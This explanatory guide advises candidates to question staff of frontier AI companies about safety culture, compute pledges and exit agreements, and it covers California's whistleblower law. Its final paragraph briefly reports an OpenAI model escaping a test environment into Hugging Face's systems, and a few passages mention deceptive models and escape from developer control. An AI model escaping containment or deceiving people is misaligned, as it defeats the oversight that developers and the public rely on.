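# Asking current and former employees about a frontier AI company before joining it

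## What career advisers tell people to check

Before joining a frontier AI company, some candidates ask its current and former employees how it handles risk. Frontier AI companies, or "labs", build the most capable AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These candidates want to reduce the dangers of AI, and they are considering an offer from a company that may be adding to them. Many would join as safety staff, who work to reduce serious harm from the company's models through research, testing, policy or security.

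Someone who studies how to keep advanced models under control can often find stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators inside a frontier AI company than outside. But most jobs there help the company build more powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a long review by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that "it's complicated": such a job may be the most useful one some readers could take, but some of the jobs may be extremely harmful.

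### What adverts and interviews leave open

OpenAI's advert for a threat modeler, which appeared on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, offers $325,000 a year to someone who will "own" the company's approach to identifying, modelling and forecasting catastrophic risks. The advert describes the work, but not whether a worrying forecast has ever delayed a product. Recruiters have little reason to volunteer that information, and neither do interviewers, who are selling the job while they assess the applicant.

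Some hiring posts go further. In *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, the writer guesses that their own views drive about half of the team's priorities, but calls this "a completely made up number". This candid estimate is useful to anyone considering joining the team. The team's influence on the rest of Google DeepMind is harder to describe in a hiring post.

Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies why models behave as they do, said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that people easily picture a large organisation as a single decision maker with a single aim, and so predict its behaviour badly. Past about a thousand people, many staff hold some power to decide, and a question reaches senior managers only if it is important or if enough people disagree. Nanda had once assumed that a company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything else,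 which would leave a safety team little to do. Nanda has since found, from working inside a company, that busy people miss things, and that a safety team can get a measure adopted because nobody minds and the team does the work. If Nanda is right, an applicant needs to know about one particular team and the managers above it, and few outsiders can help with that.

Insiders know how the company treats risk in practice, including what happens when someone objects to a decision. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, who had spoken to many people before accepting, counts learning about this safety culture among the reasons to join. Employees can learn how a company designs and releases its models, including the office politics involved. An applicant who questions an employee is trying to learn some of this before joining.

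A commenter on *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* who had experience inside a lab thought that many employees felt unable to share honest criticism beyond a few trusted people. The commenter put confidentiality agreements first among the causes. These are contracts not to reveal certain information, and they may also cover their own existence. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even truthfully. The commenter could not recall the financial penalties attached to one ever affecting a decision. Employees may therefore say things in a private conversation that they would not post, although a confidentiality agreement binds them in private too.

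### The 80,000 Hours review

80,000 Hours first published its review in June 2023, rewrote it in August 2024 after becoming more worried about the companies over the previous year, and has made small edits since. The original, also posted on a forum as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, described OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "reasonably inclined towards safety". 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was hard for outsiders to tell which of them was balancing success and caution well, and declined to say which to join. Under the heading "Consult others", it advised readers to discuss any role in advance, ideally with someone in the field who worried about the risks. It also offered free one-to-one calls and help with making connections.

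The rewritten review keeps that offer. Such introductions can be useful. Looking back on an 80,000 Hours advising call from years earlier, Nanda thought its most useful result was contact with established researchers. That call was about whether to enter the field, so it is only indirect evidence for someone who already has a job offer. A newer 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, addresses people who work at a frontier company or expect to soon, and promotes the same advising service.

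In the 2024 version of its review, 80,000 Hours also tells readers to investigate for themselves and decide whether they trust a company's actions and leadership enough to want it to succeed. The answer matters more for some jobs than others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft does good at any company, however responsible, but that the value of communications work depends heavily on the employer. It advises against sales, fundraising, product and most other non-safety roles unless people trust the leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company. On this reasoning, the check matters most to people considering non-safety roles. Safety staff still need it, because a company can hire them and then give their work too few resources. The review also mentions companies that steered applicants for risk-reducing roles towards other roles during hiring, which candidates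 can watch for before signing.

80,000 Hours warns that managers and colleagues will be excited to describe the good the company does. Most will be honest, but they are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions". This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people available to answer differ from the whole group. 80,000 Hours would prefer readers to look at large expenditures, corporate deals and other costly investments. These are costly signals, actions expensive enough that a company would be unlikely to take them only for appearance.

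That preference is reasonable, but employees are still needed as sources. An outsider can see a company announce a budget for safety research, but the researchers know whether the money or computing power reached them, and the public usually doesn't.

The remaining piece of advice is to be ready to quit. High pay, and pay that rewards staying, can hold people in a job after they have decided they should leave; the 2023 version suggested savings to cover six to twelve months, whatever one's career. The terms of departure bear on this as well. The review cites OpenAI, which until May 2024 used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements. In the summary that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) reposted, people who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning company shares or similar units that they had already earned. (A related document, the general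 release, is one in which a departing employee gives up legal claims against the company, sometimes with other promises attached.)

80,000 Hours tells readers to investigate, to talk the choice over with others, and to be wary of what staff believe. Its review doesn't list questions for current or former employees or directly tell readers to interview them. Questioning insiders is a sensible way to follow the advice, but that conclusion is an inference.

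### Other advice, for and against

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, came closer to recommending that people ask employees in a May 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*. He said much of the reasoning about which lab to join is shallow and amounts to a feeling that a company has good vibes. He would treat these companies as political actors, whose leaders have many incentives and some ignoble goals, and then look at whether the leaders made the hard choice in particular cases and followed through on their commitments. He also asked, "What do people say about this person's character who know them well?"

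The people who know a chief executive well include many colleagues and former colleagues, so anyone who takes that question seriously will end up talking to insiders or reading what they have written. Todd did not say this explicitly, and the interview's only direct recommendation to talk to people at a company came in answer to a question about how to get hired there.

Todd is at least as concerned with the candidate as with the company. Concluding that a well-paid job at a famous, fast-growing firm is the best way to help the world is very convenient, so Todd wants people who reach that conclusion to question their motives. It can help to have close friends who will call them out, and to commit in writing to what they will do if certain things happen. Todd also expects people to become more like their colleagues, and thinks that most people who consider a company reckless can't manage to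 join it and improve it. Asking about safety culture therefore tells candidates about the employer and also gives them some idea of what they may come to find normal after two years there.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a single test of whether a company can notice that its efforts are failing and stop scaling up its models until it understands more. The essay argues that every major lab fails this test and that people who join will probably fail with it. It credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark alignment research (work on making models do what people intend) but still advises against joining. If the essay is right, talking to a thoughtful employee can't make an offer worth accepting. Asking employees is useful only to someone who believes, as 80,000 Hours does, that some labs are probably much more responsible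 than others, or that some roles do good even at a bad lab.

### The job board dispute

80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which directs people to these companies before any adviser has spoken to them. 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) reports that roughly 88% of users since a change of strategy in 2025 had clicked only or mostly on roles relevant to transformative AI. In the summer of 2024, the board became the subject of an argument about how much of what an employer says an adviser can accept without checking.

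In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July, Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon (2024), asked 80,000 Hours and similar services to stop listing OpenAI. Arnold accused the company of manipulation, recklessness and failing to prioritise meaningful work on existential safety. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control future systems, and by Arnold's account it delivered nowhere near that. Its secret non-disparagement agreements also made it hard for outsiders to form an accurate impression of the company. Much like an applicant checking with former employees, Arnold drew on the views of several, who had said, some publicly and some in private, that OpenAI's safety culture did not look ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.

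Arnold accepted that some people might do good at OpenAI if they arrived with a plan and a lot of context, but objected that a job board sends in people who have neither.

Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, agreed with much of this and had lost confidence that OpenAI would prioritise existential safety. But Barnes replied that the board was there to give people access to useful roles, and that a listing was not an endorsement of the organisation. After the previous month's news stories, Barnes had already cut the OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. Each company's entry also linked to the career review.

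Arnold then asked how Barnes would know if OpenAI were labelling ordinary product work "alignment", and estimated a 60% chance that one of the listed alignment jobs was closer to building more capable models. Barnes judged by team, and did not expect the teams' published descriptions to be straightforward lies. If a team's research did not match its description, that would count against listing the team. Barnes granted that teams might lack resources, and that one team's safety work might blend into product work.

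Neither of them could settle this from outside. A team's members know what they asked for and did not get, but its published research shows only the work they finished. Another participant doubted that the listings helped even if the jobs were real, because anyone who hears of OpenAI's vacancies only through a job board is unlikely to contribute much to safety there. Others answered that a harmful organisation can still have a role in which the right person does a lot of good.

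80,000 Hours kept the listings but changed the notice beside them. From 5 July, the notice stated that 80,000 Hours recommended specific positions at OpenAI and did not necessarily recommend others. About a month later, Barnes replaced "recommend" with "post" for the positions on the board. For all three labs, "considerations" became "concerns about doing harm". Barnes also added a sentence on "concerns around OpenAI's HR practices", with a link to a newspaper report about contract clauses that stopped staff from talking to regulators. One reader welcomed the change but would have linked to a different story. This reader would first warn a friend who wanted to join OpenAI that the company had been willing to threaten the stock that people had already earned.

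The wording has since become stronger. In March 2026, 80,000 Hours cited concerns about OpenAI's safety record in a notice on its *OpenAI* page and said it did "not recommend almost any roles" there. It still listed 30 openings in safety, policy and security. It reasoned that OpenAI might create AGI within a decade and that safety and security work could then be extremely important. It suggested that anyone with an offer from OpenAI consider contacting its advisers.

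By late November 2026, the notice above the 38 openings on 80,000 Hours' *Anthropic* page accused the frontier companies of "gambling with our future". 80,000 Hours published this despite a connection to Anthropic, which it discloses in the career review: a cofounder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. The notice tells readers to take a safety role at any frontier company only if they have a confident case for its effect on safety, compared with their other options, and have discussed that case with others. 80,000 Hours called talking to other people worthwhile in 2023, and now advises against taking the job without it.

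## What to ask about safety culture and the influence of safety staff

An applicant learns more by asking about events, such as a delayed release or a request that a manager refused, than by asking "Does safety matter here?" Almost anyone who works at a frontier AI company will answer yes to that question, and most will mean it. Someone describing an event has to supply details, and the applicant can ask somebody else about the same event. The public evidence about what has happened at particular companies, most of which concerns OpenAI, suggests which events to ask about.

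### Whom to ask

The applicant's future manager knows best what the team asked for this year, what it got, and whose support it depends on, but may describe the team favorably because they have a post to fill. Safety staff on other teams usually aren't hiring, and they know how their own requests fared, which helps the applicant judge whether one team's good year is typical.

Staff outside the safety team can describe how safety reviews affect their work. An engineer who ships models, for example, can say whether a review ever changed a plan or was just paperwork done after managers had set the release date. If the engineer can't name anyone on the safety team, the team probably has little influence on that engineer's work.

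People who left in the past year know the current managers and no longer work for them, though exit terms may restrict what they say and some will still be angry. People who left earlier know less about today's teams, but they remember what the company promised before most of its present staff arrived. At a young company, that can be only a few years ago. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, said he was one of its longest-serving employees when he resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). To learn about events at OpenAI before 2023, an applicant will mostly need to ask people who have left.

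In the same 80,000 Hours interview, published in September 2025, Nanda gave advice on reaching busy researchers. He had technical questions and mentoring in mind, but the advice also applies to applicants' questions about safety culture. Team leads get the most email and answer the least of it, so he suggests writing to someone who joined in the last six months, or to a paper's first author instead of the senior name at the end. He recommends a short message with a question that takes a minute to answer. A recent joiner may never have seen a budget request fail or a launch in dispute, though, and may be most useful for introducing the applicant to someone who has.

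It also helps to read the public record first. *The OpenAI Files*, which two nonprofit watchdogs compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insider accounts, covers governance, leadership and safety culture at OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). An applicant who knows that material can ask an insider whether a particular episode happened as described, instead of using the conversation to learn what is already public.

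### Questions about events

**Who can delay a release, and when did someone last do it?** In a strong answer, the employee names a role, a rough date and what changed as a result. Confidentiality may prevent them from naming the model, but they can say "the testers found a problem last spring and we launched three weeks late" without revealing much. In a weak answer, the employee only describes the review committee. If no release has needed delaying, the applicant can ask what test result would stop a launch and who would have to agree.

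Candidates can also ask whether the company has ever released anything before its safety review. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified in 2026 that GPT-4 reached users in India before the company's safety board had reviewed it, according to a summary on NeuronFeed.

**How much computing power did the team ask for last quarter, and how much did it get?** Safety researchers need chips to run experiments on large models. "We got about half, like everyone else" is a useful answer because the applicant can compare it with what other teams report. An employee who repeats a public pledge or gives a headcount hasn't answered the question. For example, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety there, and listed groups for guardrails, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations (The Verge Today, *About 200 people work on safety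 at OpenAI*, 2026). An applicant can't tell from this whether the alignment group can run the experiments it wants.

**What happened to the last person who objected?** The objector may well have lost the argument, which isn't a bad sign by itself. It matters more whether someone with authority gave them reasons and whether they still get interesting work. "We have a very open culture" is a weak answer. So is not remembering any objection, since a company of thousands that builds something this contentious must have had some.

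If the person has left, the applicant should try to talk to them too, because the public record may not make clear why they left. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. An outsider can't tell from those reports whether the researchers' opinions about safety played a part in the dismissals, but close colleagues might know.

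**Who approves publication, and what did they last turn down?** Approval practices differ between labs and even between teams in one lab. A good informant can say who signs off, how long it takes, and whether the team has published a result that embarrassed the company. A long list of papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because it omits papers that managers blocked. The answer also matters for the applicant's career, since Nanda calls a paper a "portable credential" and someone who can't publish will find it harder to leave.

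**Has anyone moved from safety to product work, and who took over their safety work?** In 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, to a job on AI reasoning that included related safety work. The company was advertising for a new head at the end of 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*) and hired one from Anthropic the following February. OpenAI also broke up its mission alignment team, created in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, and moved its seven employees to other teams. The team's leader became "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

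Moving safety staff to other teams can be harmless, and can even spread safety knowledge around the company. A strong answer explains who wanted the move and what happened to their previous work. "Safety is everyone's job" is a weak answer because it leaves nobody responsible for the work that stopped.

### How safety staff get things done

According to Nanda, most people who affect safety at Google DeepMind do not argue with executives about whether to launch. Because many managers hold some power to decide, a few senior people deal with the rest of the organisation on the safety teams' behalf. He names Rohin Shah, his own manager, and Anca Dragan. He says Shah's influence comes largely from being a technical adviser whom decision makers trust, which depends on Shah saying so when an alarm is unfounded.

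The other researchers give those few people evidence and working code. They show that a technique works, reduce the resources it needs, check for side effects and often build it themselves. Nanda finds that busy decision makers accept existing code much more readily than requests for their engineers' time.

He says the people in charge of a model want to know whether a safety technique solves a problem they care about, whether it harms performance, what it costs to run, and how hard it is to install. Academic researchers often neglect side effects, but a monitor that catches criminals is no use if it also flags ordinary customers. Installation can be the hardest part. Strengthening an ethical concept inside a model, for instance, takes almost no extra computation, but someone has to change finely tuned code that many other teams rely on, and those teams may resist.

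Beth Barnes, who runs METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is more sceptical. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summarised her view for him. He said technical people join these companies hoping to steer management, then spend their days on research and never build the political skills they would need. Nanda saw some truth in this. He thought people did much better with a plan, such as supporting a capable senior person.

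If he is right, an applicant should ask which senior people argue for this team when it wants something, what they last won and lost, and who would take over that role if they left. Nanda says his team has a lot of freedom to choose its research but finds it much harder to get a technique into a model that customers use. The applicant can also ask which of the team's techniques are in such a model and who got them there.

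Nanda is a manager at the company he describes, and he used the interview to invite engineers to get in touch. His account of how decisions get made is still detailed enough for an applicant to check with someone on another team.

### The argument that incentives bend the work

Some critics think none of this makes much difference, because a company racing to build the most capable model will use safety work for that purpose whatever its staff intend. Training models on human ratings began as a way to make them follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots marketable. Researchers who learn how a model works inside may find ways to make the next one more efficient. In the critics' view, projects that don't help the business lose out when managers allocate money and chips, and the projects that survive give the company an excuse to carry on. A sincere manager can't prevent this, because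 the manager works under the same pressure.

Nanda agrees that safety work overlaps with commercial work but doesn't see this as a fault, because safety research aims to produce a model that does what people want, and customers will pay for that. He is suspicious of safety work that could never be useful, apart from work such as testing for dangers, and would judge the rest by whether it advances safety more than it advances general ability. Wiblin objected that a company would do the profitable part anyway. Nanda replied that the company would do it late and in a hurry, using the most familiar fix, while a safety team can have a better one ready. The familiar fix is usually more training examples, which he expects to fail against a model that deceives people.

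Others point out that staff also influence the company. Those who care about the risks shift their colleagues' views a little, and if they stay away, the company will hire people who care less.

These replies give a reason to think that safety staff do useful work, but they don't show that the company would accept that work when it had commercial drawbacks. If every measure the team got adopted also improved the product, the critics' account and Nanda's fit the facts equally well. To distinguish between them, an applicant can ask what the safety team has done that made a product later, slower or more expensive. One good example would be evidence of real influence. If several people couldn't think of one, that would favour the critics' account.

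### OpenAI's 20% promise

The team that Arnold said OpenAI had short-changed was superalignment. OpenAI announced it in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a post in which Leike wrote that 20% was "not a small amount". An applicant who asked Leike that month whether the company was serious would presumably have heard much the same, and Leike had good reason to believe it.

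Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to 20%. It drew chips from the ordinary budget, which the company reset every quarter. When it asked for more between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

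One of these people said that nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it in the final year. The choice matters because the pledge covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose the company's total doubled every year. A team receiving 5% of the 2023 amount annually would have 2.5% of the total after one year and 1.25% after two, and the company could still say it was keeping the pledge.

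Five sources said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought him back, but another said they had been there from the start. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips. This is the weakness one would look for after reading Nanda's account. But the team published a paper in December on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, and an outsider who judged the team by its research would have noticed nothing wrong.

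Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised to keep raising the standard of safety work, with more emphasis on testing models under development. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including John Schulman, a cofounder.

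An applicant could have found the gap well before May 2024:

| When | Whom to ask | Question | What an honest answer would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leike, as future manager | How will the company count the 20%, and who checks? | No agreed measure existed |
| Autumn 2023, after a quarterly budget | A researcher on the team | What did you ask for last quarter, and what did you get? | A share far below 20%, perhaps with refused requests |
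| From December 2023 | Anyone on the team | Who argues for your computing power now? | Nobody with Sutskever's standing |

The question for autumn is the best of these, because the answer is a number that any researcher who had waited for chips would have roughly known. Public information was enough for anyone to think of the last question. Goldman (2024) recalled that Sutskever seemed to disappear after Altman's return, and that many people wondered publicly whether Altman's side had pushed him out.

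It is harder to say whether anyone would have answered. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity, and some might have kept quiet even in a private conversation.

Not everyone agrees that closing the team was a mistake. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for putting safety researchers inside the main research division, while granting that critics had good reason to doubt it. Kolter testified that other teams had taken on some of the research. Anyone with an offer from OpenAI could ask a former member of the closed team which parts they took on.

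### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

Nanda gives the most favourable of the recent first-hand accounts. He describes colleagues at Google DeepMind who disagree with him about priorities but are neither negligent nor unreasonable. His best evidence is what happened when tests showed Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching an early warning level for help with cyberattacks. The company's safety framework already called for protective measures at the next threshold, and people outside the safety team became interested in building them. He doesn't claim that the result delayed the model.

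*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 over the danger that AI could cause human extinction. Researchers had left labs with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time important staff still at the company publicly endorsed the concern. Their endorsement is good evidence that at least some senior people at Anthropic can voice alarm and keep their jobs, but much weaker evidence that their alarm changes what the company builds. An applicant should therefore ask them what they have managed to change.

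Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI relies on trial and error, fixing its safeguards after something goes wrong, and that this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson wrote the launch reports, so he would know what testers found before each release and what managers did about it. An applicant who reached him could ask about a particular launch.

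Campbell gave her account under oath, as a witness called by Elon Musk's lawyers against OpenAI. She told the court that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity had drawn her there (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In 2024 she worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI, including the danger that a few companies would control most of the technology. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she conceded that its approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of Musk's own company, xAI. The concession is more believable because it went against the side that had called her, but she knew xAI only from outside. People who have worked at two labs can compare them from experience. Nanda worked at Anthropic before Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's new head of preparedness also came from Anthropic.

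## What to find out about exit terms

The agreements people sign when they leave a lab limit what they can tell an applicant, who will probably face similar terms later if they take the job. Applicants can object more easily before joining, when they have no equity at stake. The terms OpenAI used until May 2024 are the best documented, because insiders leaked hundreds of pages to the news site Vox.

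### How OpenAI's exit agreement worked

OpenAI staff often received most of their expected pay as equity. Because the company was private, they couldn't sell their equity on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that OpenAI organised.

The arrangement started with the paperwork for new employees, in which they agreed to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving or lose their vested equity. A general release normally just ends legal claims, so even a careful reader had little reason to worry about it.

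OpenAI showed people the release itself only when they left, and it contained much more. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that it banned them from ever criticising the company and from acknowledging that the ban existed. In return for signing, they kept vested equity they had already earned, but they could lose it if they later broke the agreement. One clause, quoted in *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, also made anyone who broke it liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur".

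The deadline could also be shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed for a second article, the exit documents expired after seven days. One person asked for another week to study them, and OpenAI replied that it needed a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and got a warning that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

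One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him that he couldn't take part in future tender offers. He would still own the equity but might never be able to turn it into money.

Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year and holds $2 million of vested equity. If she could save $100,000 a year, replacing the equity would take her 20 years. She has seven days to decide whether to sign and may not find a lawyer in that time. Even if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that OpenAI will carry out its threat to take the equity, refusing has an expected cost of $200,000, or eight months' pay. She gains only the freedom to criticise her former employer, which will earn her nothing. If she signs, she still has to watch what she says, because breaking the agreement could cost her the same $2 million.

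OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo faced almost exactly this choice. He refused to sign and expected to lose nearly $2 million. After Piper's first article, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy.

### Altman's reply and the withdrawal

The day after that article, Altman apologised in a post. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

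Documents that Vox published a few days later cast doubt on these accounts. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that holds OpenAI's equity. Those papers contained the 60-day condition. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and decide who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon had signed a separation letter that spelled out the 60-day condition. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's signature contradicted his statement.

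Chief executives sign many long documents, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he read the clauses. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, declared in a court filing in April 2025 that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation, according to Goldman (2025) in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor, but he also had a large part of his savings in OpenAI equity and stood to lose money if the lawsuit he was supporting succeeded.

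On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and released former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said those released were "a majority" of past employees. Mutual promises probably came from individually negotiated exits, so some of the most senior former employees may still be bound.

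The release letters also varied. In some, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all, while others lifted only the bans on criticism and on soliciting, which usually means recruiting former colleagues or taking clients, according to former employees who compared their letters in the comments on *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*. One person pointed out that the contract required both sides to sign any change, which left the legal force of an email unclear. Another wanted to announce the good news but realised that the ban on mentioning the agreement might still apply, so they asked OpenAI for permission and received it.

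When Vox updated its article, OpenAI had not promised that former employees could sell their equity regardless of what they had signed or said. A spokesperson said only that former staff had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that OpenAI didn't expect this to change. Anyone with an offer from OpenAI should ask what the rule is now.

### Exit terms at other companies

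In the summer of 2024, an online forum participant, citing private information, said that Anthropic had also asked employees to sign secret non-disparagement agreements. An Anthropic cofounder replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. But it had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The cofounder said that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing them since 1 June.

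Severance terms put much less pressure on people. If the researcher with $2 million of equity refused a severance deal worth three months' pay, she would give up $75,000 that she had not yet earned and keep the $2 million. But the secrecy would have the same effect on an applicant who asked her about the company.

The cofounder also wrote that some past agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal them. A former employee disputed this, saying their own agreement had explicitly banned them from discussing its existence or terms, though Anthropic had since released them. Anthropic later did not deny having offered confidential agreements and said that everyone was now free to say they had signed one. It also promised not to enforce the agreements against people who raised concerns about safety at Anthropic. That promise doesn't clearly cover other criticism, such as a complaint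 about how a manager treats staff. Anthropic said it would keep honouring mutual agreements.

At Google DeepMind, the main thing to check is the non-compete, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. California voids most non-competes, but Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable. Press reports in 2025 described terms of up to a year for some of its UK staff, who stayed on the payroll during that time. Under such a term, someone who resigned over safety could be unable to join another lab's safety team for a year. Google's shares trade publicly, so former employees don't need a tender offer to sell shares they own.

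Exit terms can differ between people a company dismisses and people who resign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the case is a reason to ask what happens to vested equity after a dismissal, since OpenAI's 2023 documents let the company cancel it.

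### What the law protects

Under the California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025), part of SB 53 and in force since 1 January 2026, a company that develops frontier models may not use a contract to stop some employees, called "covered employees", from reporting serious dangers, or punish them for doing so. These employees can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

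The California Legislature's *California § 1107* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. New York, by comparison, protects people who report a significant danger to a single person.

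Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people who work on safety, but a court may have to decide. Other employees are protected only when they report a violation of the law. Such violations now include materially false statements by a large developer about catastrophic risks, so an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can tell the Attorney General. Contractors are mostly not covered, although labs often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but an amendment removed them, according to a California Assembly analysis.

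Some invented examples show where the protection stops:

| What someone does | Does California law protect them? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the Attorney General that a model could help someone build a biological weapon and kill hundreds | Yes, if the tester has reasonable cause to believe it |
| A salesperson tells the Attorney General that a large developer lied about its safeguards against catastrophe | Yes, under the state's general whistleblower law |
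| A contractor reports the same danger as the tester | Probably not |
| The tester describes the danger to a newspaper | Not under SB 53 |
| The tester tells a job applicant that managers ignore the safety team | Not under SB 53 |

The last example matters most to an applicant. An insider who answers an applicant's questions about safety culture is talking to someone who isn't on the law's list of recipients, usually about matters well short of a catastrophe. A contract can therefore still ban criticism as long as it allows protected reports. Even a former employee with strong grounds for reporting a concern to the Attorney General may have no right to tell an applicant about it.

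Other laws also limit such bans. California protects people who disclose conduct at work that they have reason to believe is unlawful. In 2023, the federal National Labor Relations Board ruled against severance agreements that ban criticism of the employer or discussion of the agreement's terms. But that ruling rests on employees' right to organise, and may not help someone who wants to warn the public about AI. Even an unenforceable ban can affect what people do. One person who signed OpenAI's agreement later got legal advice that it probably wouldn't hold up, but signing had still had some effect because they wanted a reputation for keeping promises.

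If a company retaliates against an employee for making a protected report, SB 53 lets the employee sue for damages and ask a court for a quick order against the company. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a frontier AI company.

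Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They have to update the employee who made the report each month and share reports with directors every quarter. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both the model-size and revenue thresholds. Applicants to other labs should ask whether the company accepts that these duties apply to it.

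No single federal law protects AI whistleblowers. The law mostly protects private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the dangers that worry safety staff are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government.

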